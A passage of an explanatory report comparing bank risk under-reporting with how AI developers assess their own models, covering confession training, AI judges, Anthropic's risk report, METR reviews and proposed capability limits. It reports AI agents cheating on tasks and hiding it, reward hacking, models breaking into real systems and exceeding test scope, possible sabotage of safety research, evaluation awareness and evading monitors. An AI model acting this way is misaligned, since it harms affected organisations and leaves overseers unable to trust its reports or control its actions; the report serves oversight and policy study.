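| 5 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bank can't escape an exception by failing to calculate the day's result, because a missing figure counts as one.

An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions a year. If exceptions are independent, it has an 11 percent chance of producing five or more by bad luck, which is one reason for increasing the penalty gradually. But a gradual penalty also lets a dishonest bank benefit from understating its risk. If its daily results follow a bell curve and it understates its risk by 12 percent, it will average about five exceptions a year and have a 44 percent chance of four or fewer, which carry no penalty. If it has exactly five, the higher multiplier roughly cancels its saving from then on, but the bank has already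 benefited from a lower capital requirement. Supervisors can also ban a seriously flawed model, which is a stronger deterrent.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks took advantage of the delay, using 497 quarterly reports from large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 in 2002 to 2006, 1.52 in 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. So banks generally overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis.

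A surprising crisis would produce exceptions even at honest banks, so Begley and colleagues compared banks with one another within the same quarter and each bank with itself over time. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase of about twice the overall average. Riskier trading alone can't explain this, because a riskier bank should report a higher value at risk and still have one exception in a hundred days.

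A bank's model could still have become less accurate at about the time its capital fell. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks just above and just below the line between four and five exceptions. Banks that have just crossed it already face extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier, so they have less to lose from further exceptions. They had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below the line. This doesn't completely rule out bad models, since a bank with five recent exceptions may have a slightly worse model than one with four. But the link between low capital and exceptions was also stronger just above the line, as expected if banks were responding to the penalty.

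The reported figures also responded less to recent market volatility when banks were short of capital. This suggests that some banks chose assumptions that kept their estimates low.

The penalty comes later, when capital may be cheaper. Suppose raising a dollar of capital costs a bank 10 cents during a crisis and 2 cents a year later. The bank gains by avoiding a dollar of capital today even if it must raise almost five extra dollars next year as a penalty. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate reports.

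Backtesting therefore needs an outcome that arrives soon and that the bank can't influence much. Daily trading losses mostly meet this condition because markets set the prices, but losses on assets without a market price depend on the bank's own valuations. An AI model's mistakes can take much longer to appear. If a model approves a program and someone finds a flaw in the program a year later, the developer may already have replaced the model. A penalty could then affect the developer or a later model, but not the model that approved the program.

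### Rewarding a confession

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025 by Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to train models to report their own failures honestly. After a model answers, it is asked for a confession, a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer. A model that has cheated can therefore keep the reward it gained by cheating and get more by admitting it.

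Keeping the rewards separate also prevents a version of confidence reward hacking. If one reward covered both parts, a model might learn to break a rule in an obvious way to earn credit for an accurate confession.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it for invented facts, broken instructions, scheming and reward hacking. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 percent of all cases, so the share of its misbehaviour that it hid depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about a fifth if it misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, and nearly half if it misbehaved in 10 percent. The model often confessed even before this training, and the training improved its honesty only modestly.

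A model's incentive to confess depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose the judge recognises 95 percent of true confessions but catches only 30 percent of false denials. A model that has cheated can expect a reward of 0.95 for admitting it and 0.70 for denying it, so honesty is the better choice even though the judge misses most false denials. If the judge recognises only 60 percent of true confessions, denial becomes the better choice. A judge that accepts confessions too easily could also reward a model for admitting to things it hadn't done.

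It can be hard to recognise a confession. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents sometimes cheated on programming tasks and then reported to the user. Two AI judges found 259 reports that at least partly disclosed the problem, while another method counted only 95. Some reports mentioned the unusual code without saying that it broke the rules, and it isn't obvious whether those should count as confessions. A reward based on the lower count would have gone to at most 37 percent of the disclosures that the judges found.

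The judge could also favour related models. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found no significant sign of this when GPT and Claude judges decided whether agents had cheated. It also found that asking agents to assess each experiment's validity, with no reward for honesty, didn't reduce cheating. They cheated in 35 of 63 runs without the request and 40 of 71 with it. Confession training isn't mainly meant to prevent cheating either, so someone still has to read the confessions and act on them.

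Training a model to report its own misbehavior could also affect how it does its main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into a small set of added parameters that are switched off while the model does that task. Developers can then make the reporter flag problems as readily as they like without changing the model's ordinary answers. Training the reporter still requires examples in which someone knows what the model did.

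Researchers can get such examples by planting the behaviour themselves. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained to switch to French when it saw a particular trigger. The model almost never reported this habit before learning it, but did so more than half the time afterwards. The reports therefore seem to reflect the model's behaviour, not just the text it had seen in training. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of the habits a model has picked up, so a judge can only compare the confession with whatever evidence the model's work has left.

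## What happens when a developer's own models help to certify their safety?

A model's work often leaves more evidence than people can read, so developers have other models read it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. An AI-driven search of about 141,000 transcripts had found them. But the search missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access, and those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

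Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a follow-up search. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is a useful test of the method, but with only four incidents, a search that catches three-quarters of such cases would still catch them all about 32 percent of the time. The four may also be easier to find than most, since an earlier search had already caught three of them.

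### Models as readers and reviewers

Anthropic also relied on Claude to search for problems for its August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors chat with the models, and about 50,000 people had access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message in roughly 133 million exchanges to check for misuse. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately try to misuse a model. Staff read those 62 and another 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

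Sonnet 5 was judging people's messages here, so it had no work of its own to favour. But staff can't find what it missed by reading only the transcripts it flagged. A random sample of the others wouldn't help much either. If staff had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand was harmful, but there could still be almost 133,000 harmful exchanges among 133 million. A better test would be for staff to plant harmful messages among the ordinary ones and count how many the judge flags.

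The conflict of interest was much clearer when Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the risk report itself. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Mythos 5 called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Mythos 5 called one of the most informative about the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends).

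Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time.

The review was tougher than one might expect from the research on self-preference. Access to the internal record probably helped, since an outside expert with only the public version could not have compared the two. But a model that criticises its developer's wording won't necessarily notice or report a flaw it shares with the models under review.

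Anthropic does treat this as a danger in its report. It considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. In two of them, the model deliberately does safety research badly or sabotages a particular piece of it, which could include the tests of its successor. The safeguards include "PR reviews", which check code changes before they take effect, "automated offline monitoring" of Claude's behavior inside the company, and "sandboxing in training and evaluations". Anthropic also acknowledges that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", meaning that models may behave well partly because they have noticed they are being tested.

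### What METR could confirm

METR, an outside reviewer, also assessed the same part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives its view of the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February. The company thought its arguments probably still supported that rating, but raised it to low because of recent security incidents.

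METR describes its review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic's feedback led to minor wording changes and some improvement in method, but METR kept all its conclusions.

The argument that METR was checking has roughly this form for each kind of misalignment:

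risk = chance that it exists × harm it would do unchecked × chance that safeguards fail

Anthropic considers hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere very unlikely, but says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the low probability of such misalignment, and part of the evidence for that low probability is that nobody has observed any.

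A clean test result is more reassuring when the tests were more likely to find a problem. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a dangerous flaw before testing. If the tests would reveal the flaw 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the model is good at hiding the flaw and the tests would reveal it only 20 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8 percent. This is why Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that its models probably don't have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence.

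METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The agreement is therefore reassuring only for now, because a more capable successor could pass the same tests and be more dangerous.

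After seeing the withheld examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Mythos 5 had also objected that "the public record is poorer" without the redacted incident. Both reviewers, despite their very different ties to Anthropic, concluded that the redactions had removed something important, though not necessarily the same thing.

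METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. For a separate review in March, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, along with a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

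METR's access then improved a lot. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company hardware, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis that the METR staff publish.

A developer can still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

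Company auditors don't publish their working papers either, but investors know roughly what an auditor's approval means because auditors must follow published standards. METR had no such standards to follow, and it reports that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

### Limits that depend on a self-measured number

A developer may promise to add safeguards once its models reach a certain level, but it usually measures that level itself. In its August report, Anthropic estimated that Claude had sped up the company's research significantly, but not yet by the factor of two that matters under its policy. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since the February report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was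 low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In November, OpenAI proposed a number that several developers could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1/(typical probability the model gave to each token that came next)

If a model typically gives the right token a probability of 25 percent, its perplexity is 4. At 50 percent, its perplexity is 2, so lower perplexity means a better model. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss.

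Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, then suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become and exceed each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

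Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit by itself. Loss measures a model only after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, so it doesn't capture what the model gains from later reinforcement learning. Developers can change the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

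The first problem shows up clearly in four OpenAI models, with capability scored on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.88, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

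A developer could also adjust the measurement by changing the mix of text in the test. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.8 on ordinary prose and 1.2 on harder text, and a rule requires loss to stay above 0.90. The model would break the rule on a test that is 80 percent ordinary prose, where its loss is 0.88, but comply if the share were 70 percent, which raises its loss to 0.92. Both tests could be reasonable, like the two discount rates for the perpetual asset.

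A developer near such a limit would want its model to look less capable, just as the companies seeking import protection wanted to look less profitable. Moving effort into reinforcement learning is more like cancelling an advertising campaign to reach an earnings target. The reported number would be accurate, but the company would have changed its behavior to reach it.

Counting results on either side of a target, as researchers did with company profits, won't work when only a handful of developers each train a few large models a year. An outside evaluator could instead choose the test text and keep it secret. This would make the measurement harder to adjust, but it wouldn't reveal anything about reinforcement learning.

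Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on how a model divides text into tokens and on its training data, but still considers them useful for tracking one company's progress. Kaplan similarly treats the slopes of the two companies' curves as comparable, but not the levels.

The limit would bind Kaplan's employer, but the table supports his objection regardless. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to adjust all of these at once. But developers would still measure them in-house, and Anthropic's models already do so well on its clearest capability tests that the tests no longer register improvements.

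### Who can check a developer now

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is less clear how far these powers cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

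California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report serious incidents to the state and not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require an audit, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. In the formula for a manager's bias, the European fine makes the cost of misreporting much larger, provided that someone detects it.

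The state rules may not last. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden much of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft was stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, but not clearly better than no bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told critics that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

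Most outside testing is still voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. Governments also test models by agreement with developers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

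The institute published its findings ten days before Anthropic's risk report came out, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts by then. So an outsider had relevant evidence that the developer's own assessment didn't fully consider. But the outside testing carried its own risk, because the institute had deliberately left the internet connected, which was then its standard practice.

These arrangements differ from a company audit in several ways:

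| | Audit of a listed US company | METR's work at Anthropic | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The company needs an audit to stay listed, and managers may not mislead the auditor | Anthropic grants it | The Commission can demand it by law |
| Who pays | The company, through a committee of outside directors | Mainly METR's donors | The public |
| Liability | Investors and regulators can sue the auditor | METR has no comparable legal duty to the public | Developers can challenge decisions in EU courts |
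| Standards | Detailed public rules for accounts and audits | No settled rules | The AI Act and a code of practice |

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. METR's criticisms suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, but the criticisms don't give METR any power to make Anthropic respond.

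In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises access for evaluators from several organisations, which would reduce the dependence on METR. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is also something like an audit committee and can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not asked for one by mid-August.

Others have proposed more formal audits. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues suggested four levels of assurance for frontier developers. The lowest resembles today's limited outside testing, and the highest would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also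 to look for a lenient certifier, much as insurers shopped around for favorable bond prices.

### The case against compulsory audits

Cost is probably the weakest objection for the largest developers. When American companies were first required to have their internal financial controls audited, the average cost was about $4.4 million, according to a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International. A frontier developer spends far more than that on computing, though a similar bill could deter a small company.

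Delay could be a bigger problem. METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on October 20, more than three months after the period it covered, and Anthropic had already released a newer model by then. Waiting for an audit before each release would put developers behind any competitor that didn't have to wait, but audits finished after release would often describe models that developers had already replaced.

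Developers also have real secrets to protect. Pachocki acknowledged that even OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Auditors can keep secrets, as accountants do, but each person given access to a developer's systems adds to the risk of a leak. And when auditors keep what they see confidential, the public has to trust their conclusion without seeing most of the evidence.

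There may also be too few qualified auditors. Six METR staff can't read 9.2 million transcripts, let alone 481 million. They would have to rely on samples or on language models, and if the best available reader is another Claude model, the audit could miss the same things as Anthropic's own search. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for the developers or know people who work there, so strict independence rules would make the shortage worse.

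The most serious objection is that an audit could create unwarranted confidence. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years, even though it had far more established standards to follow than an AI auditor would. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because developers don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A model might do well on an alignment benchmark just because training taught it to. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can develop better standards, but this conflicts with developers' wish for secrecy.

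This is a stronger argument against a pass-or-fail certificate than against compulsory access. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but rejected much of the reasoning behind it. A certificate would have recorded only the agreement. A law could require developers to open their records and answer an auditor's questions, and still let the auditor conclude that the evidence doesn't show whether a model is safe.
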